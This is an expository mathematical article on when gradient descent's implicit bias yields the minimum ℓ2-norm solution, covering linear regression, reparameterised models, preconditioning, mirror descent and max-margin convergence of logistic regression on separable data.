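# When gradient descent's implicit bias is a minimum ℓ2 norm of the parameters, and when it is not

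## The question, and the terms needed to state it

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means finding parameter values that make the function agree with a set of examples. The simplest kind, a linear model, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers, with a nonlinear step between layers. The most common such step is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Models are usually trained by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how wrong the model is on the examples (the loss) and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

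A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters that many different settings fit the training data exactly. Take a linear model with two weights and one training example, the input (1, 2) with the target 5. A perfect fit needs w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and a line of weight pairs satisfies this equation, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−5, 5). These are called zero-loss solutions, or interpolators. They all predict 5 for the training example, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 5 and −5.

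Real networks have the same freedom on a larger scale. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network of 1,649,402 parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With no explicit regularisation (no penalty or other device to keep the model simple), it classified every training image correctly, and 85.75% of the images it had not seen. When they trained the same network on random labels, it again fitted the training set perfectly, but scored 9.78% on new images, which is chance level. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. If those n points include the test images with wrong labels, it follows that a large enough network has a setting of its weights that gets every training image right and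 every test image wrong.

### What gradient descent does when many fits are perfect

Let θ be the list of all parameters and L(θ) the training loss. One step of gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter and the step size η is a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version commonly used in practice, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Theorists often work instead with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), because it is often easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

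The gradient is zero at every zero-loss solution, so gradient descent stops at whichever one it reaches. The loss alone therefore does not determine where the run ends. In a linear model, the curvature of the loss is also identical at every solution, as Zhang and colleagues showed, so it cannot be used to distinguish good fits from bad ones.

The starting point and the path therefore determine which solution gradient descent reaches. In the two-weight example, the gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights can only move along that direction. Starting from (0, 0) they reach (1, 2), and starting from (3, 0) they reach (3.4, 0.8). Both solutions fit exactly. This selection is called implicit bias, or implicit regularisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as the preference over solutions that the algorithm, the initialisation,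 the parameterisation and the path induce when the objective contains no penalty.

The suggestion that the bias is toward small parameters goes back to Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and kept adding hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error, yet the test error kept falling well past that size, so something other than network size was evidently keeping the models simple. By analogy with matrix factorisation, where limiting the size of the factors works well, they conjectured that the optimisation was "implicitly biasing us toward low-norm models", though they wrote that they did not know what the hidden notion of complexity was. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues showed that in a linear model, SGD that starts from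 zero and fits the data exactly ends at the fit of smallest norm. They added that this norm does not predict how well a model generalises. The common account, in which gradient descent simply finds the minimum-norm solution, comes from merging the conjecture about networks with the theorem about linear models.

### Losses that reach zero and losses that never do

The meaning of "the solution" depends on the loss. The squared loss of a prediction f(x) for a target y is (f(x) − y)², so a prediction of 3 for a target of 5 has a loss of 4. This loss reaches zero at finite parameter values, so one can ask which zero-loss solution a run arrives at.

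In classification with two classes labelled +1 and −1, the model outputs a score whose sign is the predicted label. The margin m is the label times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) and the exponential loss is e^(−m). The logistic loss is about 0.31 at a margin of 1 and about 0.000045 at a margin of 10, but it never reaches zero at any finite margin. Losses that decay exponentially as the margin grows are called exponential-tailed.

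Data are separable when some setting of the model classifies every example correctly. For a single weight w and the score wx, the inputs 1 (labelled +1) and −2 (labelled −1) are separable, since any positive w classifies both correctly. If the second input were 2 instead, no w would classify both correctly. On separable data, scaling up a correct set of linear weights raises every margin, so an exponential-tailed loss can always fall further without reaching zero, and the weights grow without bound. Neyshabur and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments and avoided it by changing the loss so that it became exactly zero once the margin was large enough.

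### Four versions of the claim

The ℓ2 norm of the parameters, ‖θ‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Under squared loss the minimum-norm claim in its plainest form is that training ends at the zero-loss solution nearest the origin:

θ(∞) = the θ with the smallest ‖θ‖ among all θ with L(θ) = 0.

In the two-weight example that point is (1, 2), with norm √5 ≈ 2.24, and a run from (0, 0) does end there.

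The results one can prove are usually about distance from the starting point. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, state that for linear regression, gradient descent from an arbitrary start selects the solution closest to the initialisation, if it converges. This matches the plain claim only when the start is zero. The run from (3, 0) ended at (3.4, 0.8), whose norm of 3.49 is more than 1.5 times the minimum. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved the nearest-to-start version for one nonlinear model, a single neuron σ(w·x) whose activation σ is strictly monotonic. It holds there because σ(w·x) = y is equivalent to the linear equation w·x = σ⁻¹(y).

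For an exponential-tailed loss on separable data, the parameters never stop growing, so the claim has to be about their direction, θ/‖θ‖, rather than a final parameter vector. For a linear classifier, the limiting direction is the max-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with class label +1. Every w with w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 classifies it correctly, which is half of all directions, and the shortest w with a margin of 1 is (0.2, 0.4). Gradient flow started from (3, 0) moves the weights through (3 + s, 2s), where s grows without bound, so their direction tends to that of (1, 2). The starting point affects the direction less and less, but its effect disappears only in the limit of infinite training.

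The weakest version is a bound on the norm. Vardi and Shamir showed that for a single ReLU neuron under squared loss, if gradient flow from zero converges to a zero-loss solution, the norm of that solution is at most twice the minimum. This limits the size of the parameters but does not identify them. In the two-weight example, such a bound would allow both (1, 2) and (4, 0.5), which has norm 4.03.

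Most of these statements have the form "if training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches this particular one". Zhao rightly treats whether gradient descent reaches zero loss at all as a separate question, which is harder for nonlinear models.

### Homogeneous models and KKT points

Stating the direction version for nonlinear classifiers requires two more terms. A model is homogeneous of degree D if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power D. A linear model has degree 1. The one-parameter model u²x has degree 2, since doubling u quadruples the output. Vardi notes that a ReLU network is homogeneous if it has no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and no bias terms (constants added inside a layer) except perhaps in the first hidden layer. The model x + ux, which has a skip connection, is not homogeneous because doubling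 u changes the output by a factor that depends on u. Multiplying the parameters of a homogeneous classifier by a positive number scales its scores without changing its predictions, so the direction of θ alone determines those predictions.

The max-margin problem for a homogeneous model is to minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to every margin being at least 1. A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this problem is a θ that meets the constraints and equals a weighted sum of the margins' gradients, with nonnegative weights that are zero for every example whose margin exceeds 1. It is the constrained counterpart of a point where the derivative is zero. For a linear classifier the only KKT point is the minimum, but for other models a KKT point need not even be a local minimum.

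Gradient flow can converge in direction to a KKT point that does not have minimum norm. For example, let the score be u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, which is homogeneous of degree 2, and let the data again be the input (1, 2) with label +1. The constraint is u₁² + 2u₂² ≥ 1, and the smallest sum of squares that satisfies it is 0.5, at u = (0, 0.71). But u = (1, 0) is also a KKT point, because its margin is exactly 1 and u is half the margin's gradient, (2, 0). Its sum of squares is 1, and it is not a local minimum, since moving a little weight from u₁ to u₂ lowers the sum while keeping the margin at 1. The gradient for u₂ is proportional to u₂, so a run that starts with u₁ > 0 and u₂ = 0 keeps u₂ at zero and converges in direction to (1, 0).

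### Small parameters are not the same thing as a simple function

Many parameter settings of a model can compute the same function, and so give the same predictions. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, illustrate this with a single ReLU neuron, v·max(0, w·x). Dividing v by any positive number and multiplying w by the same number leaves its output unchanged. With a one-dimensional input, (v, w) = (1, 4) and (v, w) = (2, 2) both compute 4·max(0, x), but their sums of squares are 17 and 8. The smallest possible sum for this function is 8, because v² + w² is never less than 2|v||w|, and |v||w| must equal 4.

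So to learn what a small parameter norm means for functions, one takes each function at its cheapest. The induced complexity R(f), which the literature also calls the representation cost, is the smallest parameter norm with which the model can represent f. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, use the norm itself. Others use its square, which ranks functions identically and gives cleaner formulas:

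R(f) = the smallest ‖θ‖² among all θ that compute f.

With this definition, minimising a loss plus λ‖θ‖² over parameters is the same problem as minimising the loss plus λR(f) over functions. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) uses this equivalence to describe the effect of an explicit ℓ2 penalty.

For a plain linear model, each function has one weight vector and R is just ‖w‖². Now keep the same linear functions but write the weights as w = u² − v², with the squares taken elementwise. The parameters are u and v, and the cost of the i-th weight is uᵢ² + vᵢ², subject to uᵢ² − vᵢ² = wᵢ. Since

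uᵢ² + vᵢ² = wᵢ + 2vᵢ² = −wᵢ + 2uᵢ²,

the cost is at least wᵢ and at least −wᵢ, hence at least |wᵢ|. Setting vᵢ = 0 when wᵢ is positive, and uᵢ = 0 when it is negative, attains that bound. Adding up over i gives

R = |w₁| + |w₂| + … , the ℓ1 norm of w.

An ℓ2 preference over u and v is therefore an ℓ1 preference over w, which selects a different function than an ℓ2 preference over w would. On the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the point with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (1, 2), whose ℓ1 norm is 3. The point with the smallest ℓ1 norm, 2.5, is (0, 2.5). For the new input (1, 0), the first fit predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. Small ℓ1 norm tends to go with sparse weights, many of them exactly zero, and this preference for sparsity is a substantive assumption about the world that is not in the loss.

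Depth sharpens this. In the model w = u^D − v^D, which Moroshko and colleagues use as a simple stand-in for a network of D layers, the cheapest way to produce wᵢ is again to switch off one of the pair and give the other the size |wᵢ|^(1/D). Its square is |wᵢ|^(2/D), so

R = the sum over i of |wᵢ|^(2/D).

At D = 2 this is the ℓ1 norm. At D = 4 it is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 1.41 for the weights (2, 0), although their ℓ1 norms are equal, so minimizing it favors concentrated weights more than minimizing the ℓ1 norm does.

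The third example is a two-layer linear network with several outputs, W = AB, where A and B are matrices. Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries of A and B. If the inner dimension of the product is large enough, the smallest value of ‖θ‖² for a given W is twice the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. Neyshabur and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the sum of squares, and Ongie and Parhi average over the layers, so in their formulas the minimum is the nuclear norm itself. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has nuclear norm 4. Taking A = W and B = the identity gives ‖θ‖² = 12, while giving both A and B the diagonal entries √3 and 1 gives the minimum, 8. A matrix with few nonzero singular values has low rank, so a small nuclear norm plays the same role for matrices as a small ℓ1 norm does for vectors.

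If W has a single row w, its one singular value is the ℓ2 norm of w, so R is 2‖w‖. For a fully connected two-layer linear network with one output, R therefore orders linear functions by ℓ2 norm, as it does for the plain linear model. For the u² − v² model, R orders the same functions by ℓ1 norm, so which functions count as small depends on the architecture. Ongie and Parhi proved that for ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, the functions with R at most 1 form a nonconvex set, so no rescaling turns R into a norm.

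R(f) describes which functions training would favour if it minimised the parameter norm. The weaker, KKT form of the claim may not translate to functions. Moroshko and colleagues point out that the smallest-norm parameters correspond exactly to the function of smallest R, but that a stationary point of the parameter problem need not give a stationary point of the problem over functions. In the u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ example, the KKT point u = (1, 0) gives the function with weights (1, 0). The problem over functions is to minimise w₁ + w₂ subject to w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁, w₂ ≥ 0, and its only KKT point is (0, 0.5).

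## Linear regression, where the claim is exactly true

In the two-weight example, gradient descent could move the weights only along the direction of the single input, which determined where the run stopped. Every linear model under squared loss has a similar restriction, and the proof of the minimum-norm claim depends on it.

### The proof

Let the n training inputs be the rows of a matrix X with d columns, and let the vector y hold the targets. A linear model with weight vector w predicts Xw, and its loss is

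L(w) = ½‖Xw − y‖²,

where the ½ only tidies the gradient. Suppose that there are more weights than examples (d > n) and that no input is a weighted sum of the others. Then Xw = y has infinitely many solutions, whatever the targets are. Any two of them differ by a vector v with Xv = 0, which means that v is orthogonal (at right angles) to every training input.

The gradient is

∇L(w) = Xᵀ(Xw − y) = r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ,

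where xᵢ is the i-th input and rᵢ = w·xᵢ − yᵢ is the model's error on it. So the gradient is always a weighted sum of the inputs. The set of all such sums is the span of the data. Each step of gradient descent adds a vector from the span to the weights, and after any number of steps the total displacement wₜ − w₀ still lies in the span. The component of the weights orthogonal to the span keeps its initial value for the entire run.

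Now suppose the run converges to a zero-loss solution w∞, and let w be any other zero-loss solution. The vector w − w∞ is orthogonal to every input, while w∞ − w₀ is a weighted sum of inputs, so the two are orthogonal to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖w − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖w − w∞‖².

The last term is positive, so w is farther from w₀ than w∞ is. Gradient descent therefore ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point, which is the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm if w₀ = 0. Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020) give the proof in this form in *Direction Matters* and remark that the literature calls the bias "minimum-norm" because training usually starts at zero.

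The same facts give a formula. From a zero start, w∞ lies in the span, so w∞ = Xᵀa for some vector a. Putting this into Xw = y gives XXᵀa = y, and hence

w∞ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = X†y,

where X† is the pseudoinverse of X. For a general start the orthogonal component of w₀ survives, and the limit is X†y + (I − X†X)w₀, as Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, show. The matrix I − X†X strips from a vector its component in the span.

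### The step size

The proof assumed that the run converges to a perfect fit. For least squares this is easy to check. Subtracting w∞ from both sides of the update gives

wₜ₊₁ − w∞ = (I − ηXᵀX)(wₜ − w∞).

The vector wₜ − w∞ lies in the span, where all n eigenvalues of XᵀX are positive. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηs. If s₁ is the largest eigenvalue, every one of these factors is smaller than 1 in size exactly when

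0 < η < 2/s₁.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves convergence under the stricter condition η ≤ 1/s₁, which also rules out overshooting. Within the permitted range, the step size changes the path and speed of gradient descent but not the end point.

### One data point, two starting points

With a single input x = (1, 2) and target 5, the only nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX is ‖x‖² = 5, so the step size must be below 0.4 for gradient descent to converge. With η = 0.1, the error halves at every step. At (0, 0) the error is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10), so the first step reaches (0.5, 1), which predicts 2.5, and the second reaches (0.75, 1.5), which predicts 3.75. The run converges to (1, 2), which has squared norm 5. The formula gives the same solution, since XXᵀ = 5 and (1, 2) · 5/5 = (1, 2). With η = 0.5, each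 step multiplies the error by −1.5. The first step overshoots to (2.5, 5), which predicts 12.5, and the run diverges.

If gradient descent starts from (2, −1) instead, the model again predicts 0 for the training example, because (2, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 2). The error and gradient are therefore the same as in the first run, and so is every later step. Each point of this run is the corresponding point of the first run plus (2, −1), so the limit is (3, 1), with squared norm 10.

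The two runs have equal training loss at every step, but for the new input (1, 0) the first final model predicts 1 and the second predicts 3. The second model also has twice the squared norm, 10 rather than 5. Gradient descent leaves the component (2, −1) unchanged because the loss does not depend on it.

### Changes that leave the end point alone

The span argument does not depend on the exact shape of the squared loss. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends it to every loss that is smallest at one finite prediction, the target, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The gradient is still a weighted sum of inputs, with different weights. The argument also holds for SGD, since the gradient from a few examples is a weighted sum of their inputs. It holds for momentum, which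 adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, when training starts at zero.

SGD and full gradient descent may still approach the shared end point from different directions. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, which can be taken as (2, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 0, so that the solution is the origin. At a step size of 0.275, gradient descent multiplies the first weight by −0.1 at each step and the second by 0.725, so its remaining error soon lies along the second axis. SGD on one example at a time multiplies the first weight by −1.2 per pass through the data and the second by 0.45. The first weight grows in magnitude until the step size is lowered, and by then the second is almost zero, so the remaining error lies along the first axis. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for high-dimensional regression. This difference in direction matters only for runs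 that stop before they converge.

### A neuron with a strictly increasing activation

The nearest-to-start theorem of Vardi and Shamir for a single neuron σ(w·x) uses the same two ingredients. The gradient of its squared loss is

Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

which is again a weighted sum of the inputs. This is true whatever σ is, so the displacement from the start always stays in the span.

Strict monotonicity is needed for the other step, showing that w − w∞ is orthogonal to the data. It lets us write each fitting condition as the linear equation w·xᵢ = σ⁻¹(yᵢ). Two perfect fits therefore agree on every w·xᵢ, so their difference is orthogonal to every input and Pythagoras' theorem applies as before. For a ReLU neuron, this step can fail when a target is 0, because every w with w·xᵢ ≤ 0 fits that example.

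Convergence is less certain than in the linear case. With σ(z) = z³, the input (1, 2) and the target 27, for example, a perfect fit needs w₁ + 2w₂ = 3. The solution nearest the origin is (0.6, 1.2), and gradient flow from (0.1, 0.2) reaches it. From (0, 0), however, the weights never move, because the derivative of σ is zero there. Vardi and Shamir cite a result of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi that gradient descent does reach the nearest solution if σ is continuously differentiable and its derivative stays between two positive constants.

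### Preconditioning: a different norm

Many training methods multiply the gradient by a matrix before taking the step, usually to speed up convergence. With a fixed positive definite matrix P, called a preconditioner, the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηP∇L(wₜ).

The steps now lie in the span of Px₁, …, Pxₙ, which is in general a different set of directions. To find the end point, write w = P^(1/2)v. In terms of v the update is ordinary gradient descent on the data matrix XP^(1/2), so from a zero start it minimises ‖v‖², which equals wᵀP⁻¹w. Translating the earlier formula back to w gives

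w∞ = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y,

the form in which Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, state it.

For the data point (1, 2) with target 5, let P be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so that the first weight moves four times as fast for the same gradient. Then Px = (4, 2) and xᵀPx = 8, and training from zero ends at 5 · (4, 2)/8 = (2.5, 1.25). This fits exactly, but its squared ℓ2 norm is 7.81, while the minimum-norm fit, (1, 2), has squared norm 5. Among exact fits, (2.5, 1.25) minimises w₁²/4 + w₂², which is 3.125 there and 4.25 at the minimum-norm fit. If the first entry of P is p, the end point is 5 · (p, 2)/(p + 4), so choosing p > 0 can make training from zero end at any fit strictly between (0, 2.5) and (5, 0), with the same model, data and loss.

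Some preconditioners keep each step in the span of the data, so they don't change the end point. One example is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ with λ > 0, which in the two-weight case only divides the gradient by 5 + λ. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) proves the same for methods that rescale the whole gradient, such as normalising it or clipping it to a maximum length.

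Adam, the usual optimiser for large language models, generally doesn't find the fit with the minimum ℓ2 norm, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) studies a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The paper proves that, for a single data point, with weights starting at zero and suitably shrinking steps, this version converges to the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. On the input (1, 2) with target 5, both weights grow at the same rate and end at (5/3, 5/3). The paper also finds that Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the singular values of each update matrix, minimises the largest singular value of the weight matrix. For a model with one output, that value is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, so a simplified Muon ends at (1, 2), like gradient descent.

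### Mirror descent: a divergence instead of a norm

Mirror descent is a broader family. It uses a strictly convex function ψ, the potential, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(w) instead of to w:

∇ψ(wₜ₊₁) = ∇ψ(wₜ) − η∇L(wₜ).

With ψ(w) = ½‖w‖² this is gradient descent, and with ψ(w) = ½wᵀP⁻¹w it is gradient descent with the preconditioner P. In every case ∇ψ(wₜ) − ∇ψ(w₀) stays in the span of the data. Gunasekar and colleagues show that if the run reaches zero loss, it therefore ends at the perfect fit that minimises the Bregman divergence

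D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)·(w − w₀),

the gap between ψ at w and the tangent to ψ at w₀. For ψ(w) = ½‖w‖² the divergence is half the squared distance, which recovers the earlier theorem.

The entropy potential ψ(w) = Σᵢ (wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ), defined for positive weights, has a quite different effect. Its gradient is log w, so each update multiplies the weights, whereas gradient descent adds to them. On the same data point, log w can move only along (1, 2), so if the first weight grows by a factor c, the second grows by c². From (1, 1), where this ψ is smallest, the run ends at about (1.35, 1.82). From (0.01, 0.01), c has to be about 15.6, and the run ends at about (0.16, 2.42). Plain gradient descent from (0.01, 0.01) ends at about (1.00, 2.00), so the two methods reach very different fits from the same starting point, even though it is very close to the origin.

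Outside this family, the end point may not minimise any simple quantity. Natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse curvature of ψ at the current weights, agrees with mirror descent for infinitely small steps. With finite steps, Gunasekar and colleagues found that different step sizes led to different solutions unless ψ is quadratic. They also tested steepest descent, which picks each step according to a chosen norm, and found that even infinitely small steps did not lead to the fit nearest the start in that norm. Their counterexample has two data points, so the result for sign-based steps on one data point may well not extend to larger datasets. Ghane and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a wide class of nonlinear preconditioners, that the end point is at most a constant factor farther from the start than gradient descent's.

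### Whether the smallest norm is the right one

That gradient descent finds the minimum-norm fit does not make this fit a good one. Hastie and colleagues calculate its error when the inputs have independent, equally scaled features and the targets come from a true weight vector plus noise. Let γ be the number of weights per example, r² the squared norm of the true weights and σ² the noise variance. For γ > 1, as the dataset grows, the expected squared error in predicting the noiseless target tends to

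r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

The first term arises because the fit can recover only the part of the true weights that lies in the span of the data. With twice as many weights as examples, this term equals r²/2. A model that always predicts 0 has error r², and when r² ≤ σ² the minimum-norm fit has a larger error at every γ > 1.

On real data, a fit with a larger norm can have a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm fit for MNIST by solving a linear system that involves only the dot products between images, and got a test error of 1.2%. After they passed the images through a wavelet transform, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. The two norms are not quite comparable, because they were computed on different features.

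Which norm gives the best predictions depends on the data. Amari and colleagues compare gradient descent with preconditioning by the inverse covariance of the inputs, which for inputs with mean zero selects the fit with the smallest average squared output. The preconditioned fit is less sensitive to noise in the targets, while gradient descent has the smaller error from lost signal when the true weights have no preferred direction. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) derive the convex potential whose minimiser predicts best, which depends on the distribution of the true weights.

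## Logistic loss on a linear classifier: true in direction, and only slowly

The proof for linear regression needed gradient descent to end at zero loss, which a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss on separable data never reaches.

Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, and call the results signed points x₁, …, xₙ. The margin of example i is then w·xᵢ, and the loss is

L(w) = ℓ(w·x₁) + … + ℓ(w·xₙ),

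where ℓ is the logistic or exponential loss. Let u be any vector that classifies every example correctly, so that u·xᵢ > 0 for all i. The component of the gradient along u is the sum of ℓ′(w·xᵢ)(u·xᵢ), and every term is negative because ℓ always slopes downward. The gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite w. Gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient of a smooth loss to zero, and here the gradient can approach zero only if every margin goes to infinity. From this Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, conclude that the loss tends to zero and the norm of the weights to infinity.

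The weights therefore have no final norm, and only their direction can have a limit.

### The theorem

Soudry and colleagues proved that for any separable dataset, any starting point, any step size below a fixed limit and any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than ln ln t on the rest. Dividing by the norm, w(t)/‖w(t)‖ tends to ŵ/‖ŵ‖, the max-margin direction. A support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin explicitly, computes the same ŵ. With more than two classes and the cross-entropy loss, which generalises the logistic loss, the limit is the multi-class version of the same machine.

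The starting point affects only ρ(t), which ln t eventually outgrows.

Classifiers usually include a constant b, so that the score is w·x + b, and the easiest way to add one is to append a 1 to every input. The theorem still applies to the longer inputs, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b², while the standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone. The two can give different decision boundaries.

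### Why the limit is the max-margin direction

For the exponential loss, the negative gradient is

−∇L(w) = e^(−w·x₁)x₁ + … + e^(−w·xₙ)xₙ,

so each example pulls the weights toward itself with a strength that decays exponentially in its margin. Suppose the direction of w converges to a unit vector u, and take two examples with u·x₁ = 0.5 and u·x₂ = 0.6. Once the weights point along u, the first pulls e^(0.1‖w‖) times as hard as the second. That is a factor of 2.7 when ‖w‖ = 10 and 22,000 when ‖w‖ = 100. Late gradients thus consist almost entirely of the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors.

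The weights are the starting point plus all the gradient steps, and the starting point becomes negligible as the norm grows. So u must be a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. Rescaling u to make its smallest margin 1 gives α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 wherever the margin exceeds 1. These are the KKT conditions of the max-margin problem, and for a linear classifier only ŵ satisfies them.

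This sketch assumes that the direction converges. For gradient flow with the exponential loss, Soudry and colleagues close the gap with a short argument. Try w = ŵ ln t + w̃, with w̃ constant. A support vector has margin ln t + w̃·xᵢ, so it pulls with strength e^(−w̃·xᵢ)/t, while the trial solution moves at the speed ŵ/t. The two agree if e^(−w̃·xᵢ) = αᵢ for every support vector, and for almost every dataset some w̃ satisfies this. Now let r(t) be the difference between the true weights and the trial solution, and write zᵢ = r·xᵢ. The rate of change of ½‖r‖² has two parts:

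- Support vectors contribute αᵢ(e^(−zᵢ) − 1)zᵢ/t each, which is never positive.
- Each remaining example contributes at most a constant times t^(−θ), where θ is the smallest margin that ŵ gives to any of them.

Since θ is greater than 1, the second part has a finite integral over all time. Hence r stays bounded.

### The rates

By the formula for w(t), the loss falls like 1/t and the norm grows like ‖ŵ‖ ln t. The angle between w and ŵ shrinks like 1/ln t, because the remainder stays bounded while the ŵ term grows like ln t. The normalised margin (the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖) falls short of its maximum by at most order 1/ln t.

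Soudry and colleagues show that the bounds on the loss and the angle can't be improved in general, using gradient flow on the single signed point (1, 0). The first weight at time t is ln(t + e^(w₁(0))), and the second stays constant. Starting from (0, 1), the angle to the max-margin direction falls to 0.1 radians at t ≈ 21,000, but doesn't reach 0.01 radians until t ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³.

One might suspect that the starting point is to blame, so consider a run from zero. Take the exponential loss summed over the signed points (1, 0) and (3, 1):

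L(w) = e^(−w₁) + e^(−3w₁−w₂).

The constraints are w₁ ≥ 1 and 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest vector satisfying both is ŵ = (1, 0). It gives the two points margins of 1 and 3, so only the first is a support vector. Under gradient flow,

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) + 3e^(−3w₁−w₂) and dw₂/dt = e^(−3w₁−w₂).

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dw₁/dw₂ = e^(2w₁+w₂) + 3. With s = 2w₁ + w₂ this becomes ds/dw₂ = 2eˢ + 7. During the run s goes from 0 to infinity, so the second weight tends to

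∫₀^∞ ds/(2eˢ + 7) = ln(4.5)/7 ≈ 0.215.

Meanwhile e^(w₁) stays within 3 of t, so w₁ grows like ln t.

| Time t | Loss | w₁ | w₂ | Angle to (1, 0), radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.081 | 2.52 | 0.212 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 4.63 | 0.215 | 0.046 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.215 | 0.016 |
| 2.1 × 10⁹ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 21.5 | 0.215 | 0.010 |

The second weight has almost reached its final value by t = 10. After that, the angle shrinks only because the first weight keeps growing. Reaching an angle of 0.01 takes about two billion units of time, and halving it would take the square of that time, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

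The margin can converge faster than the direction. In this example the normalised margin is the cosine of the angle, and it is 99.9% of its maximum at t = 100. With a single support vector, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks like the square of the angle, but with several support vectors whose coefficients αᵢ are unequal, it typically shrinks only like 1/ln t.

Convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero, which makes the steps smaller. Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work by Nacson and others showing that normalising the gradient of the exponential loss improves the convergence rate to ln t/√t.

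### A rising validation loss

Soudry and colleagues point out that if the max-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the logistic loss on the validation set eventually grows in proportion to ln t, because the growing norm makes the classifier ever more confident in its mistake. The validation error can fall at the same time. They observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which the theorem doesn't cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

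"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" recommends using the validation error, not the loss, to decide when to stop. That is sensible if a larger margin means fewer errors, but nothing guarantees this for a particular dataset. In the two-point example, a new signed point (−0.1, 1) has the margin w₂ − 0.1w₁. The classifier gets this point right until t ≈ 6 and wrong from then on.

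### The early phase

An angle of 0.01 radians is a strict target. In the two-point example, gradient descent first moves along (4, 1), which is already within 0.245 radians (14°) of the max-margin direction. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) is about whether runs in general become roughly aligned this early.

Bao measures misalignment by V = 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction. According to the asymptotic theory, V shrinks like 1/ln²t, so reaching V ≤ δ takes time of order exp(1/√δ). Bao proves that in the early phase the time is O(exp(exp(−δ))), with constants that depend on the data. A matching lower bound shows that this double-exponential form is tight. The main proof is for gradient flow with the exponential loss, and Bao extends it to the logistic loss and to gradient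 descent with small steps.

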